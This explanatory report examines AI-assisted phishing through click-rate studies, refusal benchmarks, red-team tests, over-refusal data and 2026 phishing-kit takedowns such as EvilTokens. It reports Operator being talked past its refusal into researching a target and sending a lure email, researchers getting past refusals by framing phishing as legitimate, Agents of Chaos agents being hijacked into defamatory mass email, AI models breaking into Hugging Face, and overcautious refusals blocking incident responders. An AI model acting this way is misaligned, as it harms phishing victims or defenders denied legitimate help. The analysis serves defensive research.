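The participants in 2024 had answered an advertisement for a research study and then received emails about research opportunities, so the emails suited them unusually well. The researchers had also told them to expect messages. University employees in Bethany and colleagues' test had no reason to expect the email, took part in regular phishing exercises and received weekly warnings about scams. Age or student status explains only a little of the gap between the two studies, because staff in student roles clicked 14% of the time, compared with 11.5% overall. Technical knowledge did not protect people, as IT and security staff clicked 13.4% of the time.

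Many people never read the email. Only half of the university's employees opened theirs, and 23% of those who did clicked. In the 2024 experiment, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity. Heiding and colleagues therefore suggest that the share of susceptible people was higher than their figures. That may be right, but dividing the clicks by 60 would overstate the share, because the researchers counted a click as a sign of activity.

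The headline result depends most on what the AI-written email is compared with. Any email looks more effective against a weak control than against a professional's work, which is how GPT-4 could match a professional in one experiment while AI beat the control by 42 points in another. Both results are compatible with AI writing roughly as well as a competent person, and neither gives a click-through rate that would apply to a different workforce or lure.

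### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

In 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* presented the two best-known numbers as observations of real attacks. It said that when attackers build AI into phishing, "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. Readers could easily take this for a measurement from Microsoft's own systems, which screen about five billion emails a day.

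The 2026 article names no study for its click rates, but they almost certainly come from the 2024 experiment. Microsoft (2025) had already used them in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, which contrasts 54% for "AI-automated phishing emails" with 12% for "standard attempts" without giving a reference. Two sentences later, the report says that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, and cites the preprint by Heiding and colleagues, which contains all three figures. The 2026 article's only footnote cites the 2025 report, but for a statement about which countries attackers target.

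Microsoft could have got the same two numbers by measuring real campaigns, but it has described no such measurement. It would also need to know which phishing emails involved AI and how many of their recipients clicked. Without that evidence, the 54% represents 14 clicks among 26 volunteers, who received emails from researchers rather than criminals.

The 54% figure lost some context each time it was repeated. The 2025 report gave a reference near the figure. An undated Microsoft summary placed it between a count of automated attempts to create accounts and a figure on ransomware, as though all three were the same sort of statistic. The 2026 article then attributed the rate to "threat actors".

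The article also called the difference a 450% increase, but a rise in the click rate from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase, the figure Heiding and colleagues gave. The higher rate is 4.5 times the lower one. Microsoft's 2025 report gave that ratio correctly but called it a "4.5x increase".

### What an agent adds to phishing

The clearest advantage of AI agents for spear phishing is that they automate research on targets. When Heiding and colleagues worked by hand, they spent about 70% of their time finding information and the rest writing. A chatbot that only drafts emails would have saved them at most ten minutes per target, while an agent that can search the web also saves the 23 minutes of research. Spear phishing therefore gains more from agents than from text generation alone. An agent's errors cost the sender little, since an email about the wrong person's work wastes only a few cents.

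Tailoring becomes more valuable as the targets become more varied. The experts' single email worked in 2024 because everyone in the group had some connection to a university, so one research opportunity could interest them all. Heiding and colleagues expected it to do badly with a broader audience, though they did not test this. A human writer would need many different pretexts for such an audience, whereas an agent can produce a new one for each person at almost no extra cost. Czybik and colleagues' result supports the idea that tailoring is worthwhile at scale.

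Models may help criminals phish in more languages, though none of these experiments measured this. Heiding and colleagues point out that models can write good text in many languages very cheaply, and Microsoft's 2026 article lists adapting messages to local audiences among the uses the company sees. This would help criminals most where they lack fluent writers. It would also remove the spelling and grammar mistakes that some employees in Bethany and colleagues' test said they looked for.

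Software can repeat the same research and writing for thousands of people. The 2024 tool could also record which emails succeeded and use the results to revise later ones. Heiding and colleagues described this feature but did not measure whether it raised the click-through rate, so their results do not show that phishing agents learn from experience.

The text of a phishing email is only part of what persuades people. The university employees who gave away data cited the internal email address more than anything else. Good writing can't give an attacker a genuine internal address, so the attacker still needs a compromised account or a convincing imitation. Controls on accounts and senders therefore remain useful even when the text is flawless.

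Refusals did little to stop the 2024 tool. The models never refused to research a person. Most refused when openly asked for a phishing email, but the researchers easily got around this. They explained that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, which the model cannot detect.

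## The Symantec test of OpenAI's Operator

The phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues tested in 2024 took about 260 hours to build. In March 2025, researchers at the security company Symantec attempted something similar with a commercial product and a request in ordinary language. They asked Operator, the web-browsing agent that OpenAI had launched as a research preview that January, to email a colleague a script under a false pretext. Operator refused at first but later complied. Symantec's short blog post *AI: Advent of Agents Opens New Possibilities for Attackers* describes the test. SC Media's *OpenAI’s Operator AI agent can be used in phishing attacks, say researchers* dates the post to 13 March.

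### From refusal to sent email

The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could carry out an attack from start to finish with little human help. They asked Operator to find out who held a particular job at their company, find that person's email address, write a script that would collect information about a computer, and email the script to that person with a convincing lure. The target was Dick O'Brien, a member of their own team.

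Operator declined the first request because "it involves sending unsolicited emails and potentially sensitive information". This explanation left out the script and the deception, and much of it would also apply to a salesperson's cold email. The researchers then changed the request, and Operator carried it out without proof that they were entitled to make it.

Operator found O'Brien's name easily because it appears with his job title on the company's website and in the press. His email address was not public, so Operator inferred it from other addresses at Broadcom, Symantec's parent company. It read several web pages about the scripting language before writing the script, then composed an email urging O'Brien to run it. The email came from a Google account that the researchers had created for the test under the display name "IT Support". The exercise also used a fictitious name, "Eric Hogan",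 which did not stop Operator either.

Operator did more of the work than the AI in the earlier cases. AkiraBot's model only wrote text, and the 2024 phishing tool relied on custom software around its models. Operator did the research, programming, writing and sending, while the researchers set up an email account but built nothing else.

### What one test can show

Symantec reported one refusal and one success, without saying how many other versions of the request the researchers tried or whether the successful one worked again. The test therefore shows that a commercial agent could link these steps together in early 2025, but not how often one would do so.

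The test also provides little evidence about whether the attack would have worked. O'Brien was on the team running the experiment, so his reaction could not show how an unsuspecting employee would behave. Symantec called the email "reasonably convincing" but did not report whether it would have passed a company's filters or whether the script ran properly. The researchers also did not time a person doing the same four tasks. They described the work as "relatively straightforward" compared with what a skilled attacker can do, so the agent would mainly have helped someone who could not write the script.

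Before Operator's release, OpenAI's own tests had put its refusal rate for illicit tasks at 97%. Symantec's result does not contradict that figure, because a refusal rate describes a single request and a determined user can make several. If each attempt independently had a 97% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This comes to 26% after ten attempts and about 50% after 23. Real attempts are not independent, because a user can learn from each refusal, which improves the user's odds, and a provider that notices a run of refusals can close the account.

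After the test, Guy Feinberg of the security company Oasis told SC Media that organisations should give AI agents only the permissions they need and monitor what they do. This advice helps against hijacked agents, but it would not have stopped Symantec's researchers, who had chosen which accounts Operator could reach.

### Permission that a model cannot check

Many organisations send deceptive emails to their own staff as training, as the university in Bethany and colleagues' experiment did every month. The person preparing the exercise may look up an employee, invent a sender and write a lure, as a criminal would. The organisation's agreement distinguishes the exercise from an attack, but it is made outside the conversation, so the model has only the user's account of it.

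The details of Symantec's request don't show whether it came from an attacker or a legitimate security tester. Having to guess an address looks suspicious, because a company's own security team would normally have a staff directory, but outside testers sometimes start from public information to learn what a stranger could find. A sender called "IT Support" is typical of real phishing, so it is also typical of realistic training.

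How much a claim of permission should count depends on who makes it. In terms of probability:

odds of malice after the claim = odds before × (share of malicious users who make the claim ÷ share of legitimate users who make it)

If both groups are equally likely to say that they have permission, the fraction equals one and the claim doesn't help to tell them apart. It would help only if malicious users found it harder to make, but anyone can type the same sentence. A testing firm can telephone its client and wait for a signed contract. An agent could ask for a document, but anyone can forge one. Some providers therefore check customers outside the conversation, as Anthropic does before giving organisations access to the less restricted version of its strongest model.

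Another approach is to give the user's story less weight and judge the requested work itself. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two requests for identical actions with different introductions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. The paper proposes rating each request on five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex it is.

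Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety report on two versions of the same model, gives an example of this kind of judgement. A tester asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that it would work just as well outside the novel.

This approach suits requests for things that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as working malware. It is less helpful for phishing emails, which individually do limited harm and are commonly used in legitimate training exercises. A rule strict enough to stop criminals would also block those exercises.

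### Six agents and twenty researchers

Agents sometimes do try to verify who is asking. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and few restrictions on what they could do on their machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

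One researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate. They then messaged the owner's existing Discord account, asked its user to confirm who it belonged to, and treated the reply as proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that a thief who controlled the account would have given the same reply. The agents also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost the account could not have regained control.

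Two other cases involved abusive email. In one, a researcher asked an agent to send a message with a forged sender address. The agent refused, calling forgery "the basis of phishing and impersonation attacks", and several attempts to present the request as a harmless exercise failed. In the other, after the two weeks, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, invented an emergency and told it to warn all its contacts about a named man. Ash sent the defamatory message to its whole mailing list and beyond, and members of the lab complained about spam. Here an outsider hijacked the agent, but a malicious owner could have given the same order without impersonating anyone.

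The difference may be that forging a sender address is a well-known abuse, whereas warning people about a danger looks like a good deed. An agent called Jarvis showed a similar weakness. It refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but disclosed it when the stranger asked for the whole email. However, agents did not always judge requests by appearance. When a researcher tried to get an agent to spread harmful instructions to other agents, the agent decoded the disguised text and refused because of its content.

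When a researcher who owned neither of the two Claude agents asked both to move a file, one refused and the other moved it. The agents later discussed the request, and the one that had complied adopted the stricter policy. A model's refusal rate can therefore hide differences between agents that run on it, since each has its own memory and instructions.

These cases do not show how common such failures are, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find which failures were possible and did not record every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

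### Refusal rates in larger tests

Researchers have measured refusal more systematically with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that they can give to many models. AgentHarm (2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents with simulated tools and found that leading models often complied without any trickery. SafeArena (2025) contains 250 harmful and 250 harmless tasks on websites built for testing, and GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful ones. Both benchmarks tested models that are now obsolete.

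Anthropic's card, dated September 2026, gives more recent figures. The coding test used 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or code for DDoS attacks, and 61 legitimate prompts on sensitive subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times. A separate test gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

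| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Legitimate coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Anthropic gives no separate rates for spam, phishing or denial of service. It also ran the tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so customers would probably meet more obstacles than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a successor that the company released in November.

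The averages do not show how consistent the refusals were. A refusal rate of 90.3% could mean that Mythos 5.1 always complied with about six of the 61 malicious prompts and always refused the others, or that it complied with every prompt about one time in ten. In the second case, someone who sent the same request ten times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The problem Symantec found persists. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify "somewhat more readily" than Opus 5 and cooperates more readily with misuse.

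Malloy and Bissyande (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested the creation of the fake websites that phishing links lead to, which most research leaves out. They showed 40 coding agents a picture of a real website and asked each to build a copy, using five prompts per agent, which produced 200 sets of code. Every prompt included a false but innocent explanation for the request.

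The paper's methods section says that no model refused, but its results section says that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 did. The results section is more believable, at least for Opus 4.5, which processed only about 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), while most of the other models processed over 100,000.

At least 16 models produced no working website, but the paper attributes only two of these failures to refusal. Others tried and failed, and the Llama models mostly described how to build the website instead of building it. Counting every failure as a refusal would therefore make the least capable models look the safest.

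A website could work without being convincing. Malloy and Bissyande counted an attempt as a success if the code ran without errors and displayed a page. They measured similarity separately by comparing pixels, on a scale where the closest copy in the study scored 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with all five prompts but scored only 20% for similarity, whereas GPT-5 scored 96%. The researchers say some models may have recognised the danger and deliberately produced poor copies, which would be hard to distinguish from a lack of skill.

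Five prompts per model are too few to estimate a compliance rate reliably. A model that complied with 45% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all five.

### Why refusal rates from different tests don't compare

The ranking of Anthropic's models depends on the test. Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious coding requests and the highest for malicious computer tasks. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the coding requests and 85.7% of the computer tasks, but it responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 improper requests about elections. If three companies had each published one of these figures, readers might have thought their models differed greatly in safety.

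Refusal rates depend heavily on how openly the prompts state their purpose. An openly criminal request is easy to refuse, so a benchmark full of them will produce high refusal rates. Malloy and Bissyande disguised the purpose of every prompt and had no undisguised version for comparison, so their study can't show how many models would have refused an undisguised request.

Tests also measure different things. Anthropic reports how often a model refused, while SafeArena's 34.7% is the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o finished. The other 65.3% includes tasks that GPT-4o attempted but got wrong, so it is not a refusal rate. As models become more capable, they will finish more of the harmful tasks they attempt, so a completion rate can rise even when a model refuses as often as before.

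The software around a model can also affect whether it refuses. Malloy and Bissyande reached their models through a coding assistant and a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. They think hidden instructions added along the way probably caused some of the refusals. OpenAI's 97% for Operator came from a different set of tasks, so Anthropic's lower figures don't show that agents have become less safe since early 2025.

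A fair comparison would give every model the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, and record refusals separately from failures. It would also include legitimate requests, because a model could score 100% on a test with only malicious requests by refusing everything.

### What over-refusal costs defenders

Security staff handle malicious code, attack records and phishing emails every day, so their requests resemble those of attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that a safety-focused model refused about one in five requests from legitimate defensive work. Words associated with attacks nearly tripled the likelihood of refusal.

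Defenders were refused more often when they said they had permission. On the same tasks, models refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement of authorisation and 13.7% of those that did not. For requests containing attack-related words, the rates were 50.0% with such a statement and 28.7% without. The paper suggests that models may interpret these statements as attempts at manipulation. That suspicion would be justified only if malicious users claimed authorisation more often than legitimate ones, and here it penalised people for describing their work honestly.

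Most of the users a model refuses can be legitimate, even when its error rate is low. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious. At its coding-test rates, Mythos 5.1 would refuse about 90 of those 100 and fail to complete about 1,600 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. If all those failures were refusals, about 95% of the refused requests would be legitimate. The true share of malicious requests is unknown. The error rate on routine work is probably lower, because Anthropic chose sensitive prompts for its test.

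Stricter models are often less helpful. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The size of this tradeoff varies between models. Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious coding requests as Sonnet 5 but completed 99.0% of the legitimate ones, compared with Sonnet 5's 96.9%. Mythos 5 was better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which is more useful than a general tendency to refuse.

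Over-refusal hindered the response to a real intrusion in July 2026, when AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models, which it was evaluating at the time, had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face's staff wanted to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, which meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

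The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house. Hugging Face said AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, so a team with no alternative model could have lost a lot of time. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models because they cannot risk refusals or a flagged account during an attack. Delangue has a commercial reason to argue this because his company depends on open models, but the blocked requests are a real problem whether or not open models are the right solution.

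Attackers too can switch to an open-weight model, even before the attack begins. Defenders may not learn that they need one until a commercial model refuses a request during an emergency.

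## Phishing kits sold with AI features in 2026

Symantec's researchers had to persuade a commercial agent to send one phishing email. Criminals can skip that step by renting a phishing kit, which supplies the web pages, hosting and tools for taking over accounts. In 2026 several kits also offered AI features. The best documented is EvilTokens, whose customers broke into about 12,000 mailboxes at 10,000 organisations before Microsoft disrupted it in September, according to *Microsoft Disrupts AI-Powered EvilTokens Service Linked to 12,000 Hacked Inboxes* (Waqas, 2026).

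### The rental business

Phishing-as-a-service separates building an attack from carrying it out. A developer writes and maintains the software and charges a subscription, while customers choose the victims and commit the fraud. Criminals can divide the work further. Microsoft described separate services around Tycoon2FA, another large kit, for page templates, infrastructure, sending email and making money from the stolen accounts.

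The phishing-kit business is older than generative AI. *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SniperDz, a service that an Interpol-led operation closed in 2026, was about ten years old.

The sellers of EvilTokens used the messaging app Telegram and charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). The kit included email templates, phishing pages and a dashboard of captured accounts. The sellers also offered two mailing tools, demonstration videos and round-the-clock support, according to IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026). Each customer had a private workspace with an imitation of Outlook for reading victims' mail and writing to others in their name, according to *EvilTokens*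 (Devendorf, 2026), an analysis for the email security company Abnormal AI.

A year's subscription would cost about $7,500, less than half of what it cost to build Heiding and colleagues' 2024 phishing tool, which did not take over accounts. Renting would therefore make sense even for a criminal who could build a kit.

### How device-code phishing works

Typing a password on a television or a printer is awkward, so many services offer another way to sign in. The television shows a short code, which its owner enters on the service's real website using a phone or computer. The service then gives the television a token, which is data that keeps it signed in without a password.

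In device-code phishing, a criminal starts a sign-in and gets the victim to enter the code on Microsoft's real page, perhaps on the pretext of opening a shared document. The victim unknowingly approves the criminal's session. The criminal doesn't need the password, and a second proof of identity, such as a code from the victim's phone, doesn't stop the attack because the victim supplies it. CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations* reports that the access can last up to 90 days.

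Criminals used this technique before EvilTokens existed, and Microsoft described one such campaign in February 2025. The codes expire after 15 minutes, so earlier attempts often failed because the victim opened the email too late. EvilTokens automated the timing, which made the technique practical on a large scale.

### Huntress's 1,380% increase

The most quoted figure on EvilTokens comes from the security company Huntress, which monitors its customers' Microsoft accounts. In Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, the company reported that device-code phishing rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. That means there were 14.8 times as many attacks. The first period lasted six months and the second only four, so if Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose by

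14.8 × 6 ÷ 4 ≈ 22 times

If the company compared monthly averages, the 1,380% increase means the rate rose to 14.8 times its earlier level. The company's summary gives no count for either period, so the increase could have been from 10 attacks to 148 or from 1,000 to 14,800. The baseline was probably low, since the technique had been rare.

A large part of the increase came in one wave, which began on 2 March and hit 344 organisations in five countries over 16 days. Huntress then blocked the attackers' hosting company for more than 60,000 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud. If all 344 victims were among them, the wave reached about 0.6% of those tenants. Huntress told CyberScoop that it had stopped the intruders from doing anything further in every case, so a "victim" here is an organisation where somebody approved a sign-in, and it may have lost no money.

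Other estimates of the increase vary. ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026) reported a 37-fold rise in April, while Okta, which sells sign-in software, cited a 15-fold rise measured by Push Security. IT Security Guru reported a tenfold increase in the same article that gave the 1,380% figure. Each security company sees only its own customers and chooses its own starting point, so the exact growth rate is unclear, but every estimate shows that the technique spread very quickly. ThaiCERT also mentioned at least 11 kits, so EvilTokens did not account for all of the growth.

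None of these figures measures the use of AI. Huntress counted attacks that used a particular sign-in method, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. IT Security Guru's headline nevertheless presented the 1,380% figure as growth in "AI-powered phishing".

### What the AI did in EvilTokens

Huntress inferred that AI had written the emails because no two were identical, but in March its researchers told CyberScoop that they only suspected this and did not know which tool the attackers had used. In June, Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) also reported only that this variety suggested AI. Microsoft stated as fact that attackers had used generative AI to match the emails to each victim's job, with themes such as invoices and manufacturing, but it did not explain how it knew. The sellers advertised AI for tailoring emails, though their advertisements do not show how often customers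 used it.

Variety alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary software can also make every message different. Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, recovered two emails from ARToken, a service that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. The sender posed as a real supplier asking about unpaid invoices and sent the emails about four minutes apart. They were nearly the same except for short random strings. The emails that Huntress described varied more, from construction bids to requests for signatures. That is better evidence of AI, though a large set of templates and a list of company names could produce much of that variety.

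Devendorf disagrees with Huntress and Microsoft, writing that AI "is not being used to write phishing emails" but to read the victims' mail. Both accounts could be partly right. Customers may have worked in different ways, and some could have written emails with a separate chatbot that left no trace in EvilTokens.

The evidence for AI's role after a break-in is much stronger, because researchers found the models in the platform itself. The platform used Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, to summarise a victim's mail and pick out account numbers, payment amounts and deadlines, and it used an OpenAI model to translate the mail. Cisco Talos, citing the security company Sekoia, adds that the platform rated how much money was at stake in each mailbox and proposed three ways to defraud the victim's contacts. Talos identifies the translation model as GPT-4o mini, which AkiraBot also used to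 write its advertisements.

| Task | What did the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the emails | Possibly a language model | Varied wording, sellers' advertisements |
| Getting the sign-in approved | Scripts and Microsoft's real sign-in page | Observed attacks |
| Hosting pages and using stolen sessions | Rented cloud servers | Sign-in records |
| Finding mail that mentions payments | Keyword search | The customers' dashboard |
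| Summarising mail and rating victims | Llama | Analysis of the platform |
| Translating mail | An OpenAI model | Analysis of the platform |
| Selling and supporting the kit | A Telegram channel with a support team | The sellers' own posts |

Accounts of EvilTokens sometimes credit AI with work that ordinary code did. Huntress, for example, says the platform used AI to solve the problem of expiring codes, but Microsoft describes a web page script that solved it without a model.

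The models were useful mainly because they saved time. Jamie Levy of Huntress said that a person would need hours to study a mailbox and imitate its owner's style, and that the platform had cut this to minutes. A criminal who works that fast may complete a fraud before anyone notices the intrusion. Fast reading also makes small mailboxes worth searching. The 12,000 mailboxes were spread across 10,000 organisations, and few criminals would have had the patience to read them all by hand.

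Morag (2026), in *What is EvilTokens?*, sees this analysis as the service's main novelty, because earlier kits gave customers access to an account and left them to work out how to profit from it. Like AkiraBot, the service was still not much of an agent, because its models performed set tasks at fixed points and the customer decided whom to defraud. Microsoft similarly wrote of criminals in general that a person typically still runs the attack.

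OpenAI could close the account that supplied the translations, but the sellers could move Llama to their own machines.

### Tycoon2FA and Athena StealthRoute

Microsoft linked Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit not known for AI, to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. That is about ten times the number for EvilTokens, though over a longer period. Tycoon2FA placed itself between the victim and the real login page and captured the password and the session as they passed through. Microsoft described the division of labour between criminal services as the important change.

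Microsoft also said that Tycoon2FA once accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts it blocked each month. The 62% probably refers to a narrower kind of phishing that Microsoft did not specify, because the company's other figures imply a far smaller share of all phishing emails. Microsoft (2026), in a review of email threats from April to June, put Tycoon2FA's volume at 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. The same review counted 7.6 billion phishing emails in three months, or about 2.5 billion a month. Unless the total had grown enormously since 2025, Tycoon2FA's share was around 0.6%.

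The review also describes a large fraud campaign that ran on ordinary scripts. On 1 June, one sender reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, first asking for lists of unpaid customer bills and then for changes to salary payments. The scripts added an executive's name and a unique tracking number to each message, so no two of these emails were identical either. The sender saved effort by writing to general addresses such as payroll instead of researching individuals. A language model could have improved the text but was not needed to reach that many people.

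Athena StealthRoute, which Abnormal AI first identified in August 2026, relies more openly on AI. Five of the six functions in its "AI Studio" produce phishing emails and supporting material, according to *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures* (Maundrill, 2026). The sixth writes harmless-looking pages to show to security scanners. Athena does not steal passwords or tokens, so its customers need another service for that.

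Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages linked to Athena at 2,280 organisations in the six months to 9 October. The company identified them by a pattern in their links, so the figure shows how widely criminals used the platform but not how many used its AI. Abnormal AI also saw only its own customers' mail, so its count can't be reliably compared with Microsoft's 15.1 million.

### Evidence that AI has changed little

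At a conference in Dublin in November 2026, Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, argued that AI had made many attacks less effective (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). Her main phishing example was TA4903, a criminal group that used to impersonate US government agencies in sophisticated emails. After the group adopted AI tools, the text of its emails often didn't match the subject lines or attachments, and some emails had no text. The phishing sites it built with AI were simple and looked alike, which made them easier to recognise.

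Larson called the claim that AI automatically improves attackers "marketing nonsense". Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, published on 4 December, makes the same case about email attacks, stating that "the reality is much sloppier" than the hype.

The decline in TA4903's emails is better evidence than a collection of bad emails, because it lets us compare one group before and after it changed its methods. It doesn't show that the group earned less. Worse emails can still bring in more money if they cost almost nothing to produce and the group sends many more of them. Researchers are also more likely to notice AI when it fails, for example by producing a blank message, because a competent AI-written email looks like any other.

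Larson also suggested that flawless spelling can make an email less believable, since real colleagues make mistakes. That disadvantage is probably small, because GPT-4's emails did at least as well as a professional's in the university test by Bethany and colleagues.

In a sales brief, Proofpoint (2026) says that AI can automate "80–90% of the attack chain" and lets attackers personalise attacks for each victim. The brief describes what attackers could do with AI, whereas Larson, a Proofpoint researcher, was describing what many of them had done with it. Proofpoint sells AI-based filters, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise what attackers could do.

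Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations and data from over 625,000 customer organisations, concluded that AI was speeding up attacks but found little evidence of entirely new kinds. In its clearest case, an intruder had about a dozen agents write and test malicious software, which cut weeks of work to days. The agents reported in their notes almost complete success against security products, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence did not fully support this. Sophos said AI had increased the scale of email and telephone deception and improved the writing across languages, but the tricks themselves were familiar.

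Criminals disagree about AI. Sophos found one recruiter on an underground forum looking for an AI prompt specialist, while other members dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work.

EvilTokens fits Sophos's description fairly well, because it made existing crimes, device-code phishing and payment fraud, quicker and easier. Huntress's chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Axios that so much automation "democratizes access to anybody". Much of that effect comes from packaging the tools as a ready-made kit, however, because a customer who rents a working kit needs little technical skill whether or not it includes an AI model.

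### Why vendors' figures on AI phishing vary

The security company Kaseya said that AI-generated phishing "became the baseline" in 2025 and cited other industry research for a figure of 83%, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026). The Columbia University estimate for spam was 51%. Sophos gave no percentage and said that AI usually leaves no trace in the data security companies collect. It thought the true level was probably higher than any vendor could prove.

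Some figures cited about AI phishing don't measure AI use. The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204%* takes its number from the security company Cofense, which counted phishing campaigns that carried malicious software, whether or not they involved AI. Cofense believes criminals now use AI in running such campaigns.

Vendors that estimate AI's share can rarely see whether AI wrote an email, so they infer it. Some use software that classifies the text, as the Columbia researchers did. Others look for fluent language or varied wording. Hoxhunt, which sells security training, credited generative AI with raising the quality of phishing emails and described many of them as grammatically perfect. But criminals could already produce correct emails without AI by writing carefully or copying a real company's email.

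The records behind a campaign are much stronger evidence. SentinelOne had AkiraBot's files, and Sophos found the malware agents' work on a machine it could examine. Such finds are too rare to produce a percentage for all phishing.

When vendors rely on the text, their errors can change the result a great deal:

reported share = (AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false alarm rate)

Suppose AI wrote 10% of a set of emails, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 20% of the human-written ones. It would flag 27% of the whole set as AI-written. If its false alarm rate were 2% instead, it would flag about 11%. Treating good grammar as a sign of AI is likely to produce many false alarms.

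The result also depends on whether a vendor counts emails or campaigns. If one campaign sends a million copies of a human-written email and 99 others each send 1,000 AI-written ones, AI accounts for 99% of the campaigns and 9% of the emails. Vendors may disagree about how much help makes an email "AI-generated", since a criminal might ask a model for the whole text or only for a translation.

### Takedowns and arrests

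Microsoft seized 330 of Tycoon2FA's web domains in early March 2026, working with Europol and other companies. By June the service's volume had fallen to 1.2 million messages a month, 92% below its average for the second half of 2025. Some of that decline came before the seizure. The monthly changes Microsoft published imply about 8.7 million messages in February, so volume fell about 86% from February to June. Microsoft said no single service had replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale by the end of June.

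The takedown had a much smaller effect on phishing as a whole. Microsoft detected 2.7 billion phishing emails in April and 2.4 billion in June. Tycoon2FA's volume fell by less than five million over the same months, which accounts for under 2% of the decline. The effect was clearer on attacks that put the phishing page behind a CAPTCHA, which Tycoon2FA had dominated. These attacks fell by 81% between March and June.

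Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* describes how many of Tycoon2FA's customers moved to other kits and techniques. Okta and Proofpoint both saw signs that some criminals had switched to device-code phishing. This probably added to the growth of device-code phishing later in the spring, but the main EvilTokens wave began on 2 March, too early for the takedown to have been its main cause.

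Blocking servers had a shorter effect. The March wave ran through Railway, a legitimate cloud company that makes it easy to put software online. Railway said it banned the accounts and blocked the domains that Huntress reported on 6 March, but Huntress later told CyberScoop that it was still seeing more than 50 compromises a day. Huntress then blocked Railway's addresses itself, which by its count prevented over 600 incidents before the attackers moved to another host within days. Railway said it had to balance catching abuse against disrupting honest users, and that a change to its automated enforcement had caused a customer outage in February.

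The September action against EvilTokens targeted its alleged operators as well as its servers. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit that helps health organisations share security information, obtained a US court order. *Microsoft et la police britannique démantèlent EvilToken, le service de phishing* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Microsoft seized 50 websites and London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men aged 32 and 38. Greig reports that police released both men on bail while the investigation continued, and that Microsoft believed others had also supported the service.

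The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took part in the EvilTokens investigation (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*). *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company SpyCloud contributed data on more than 8,700 compromised accounts.

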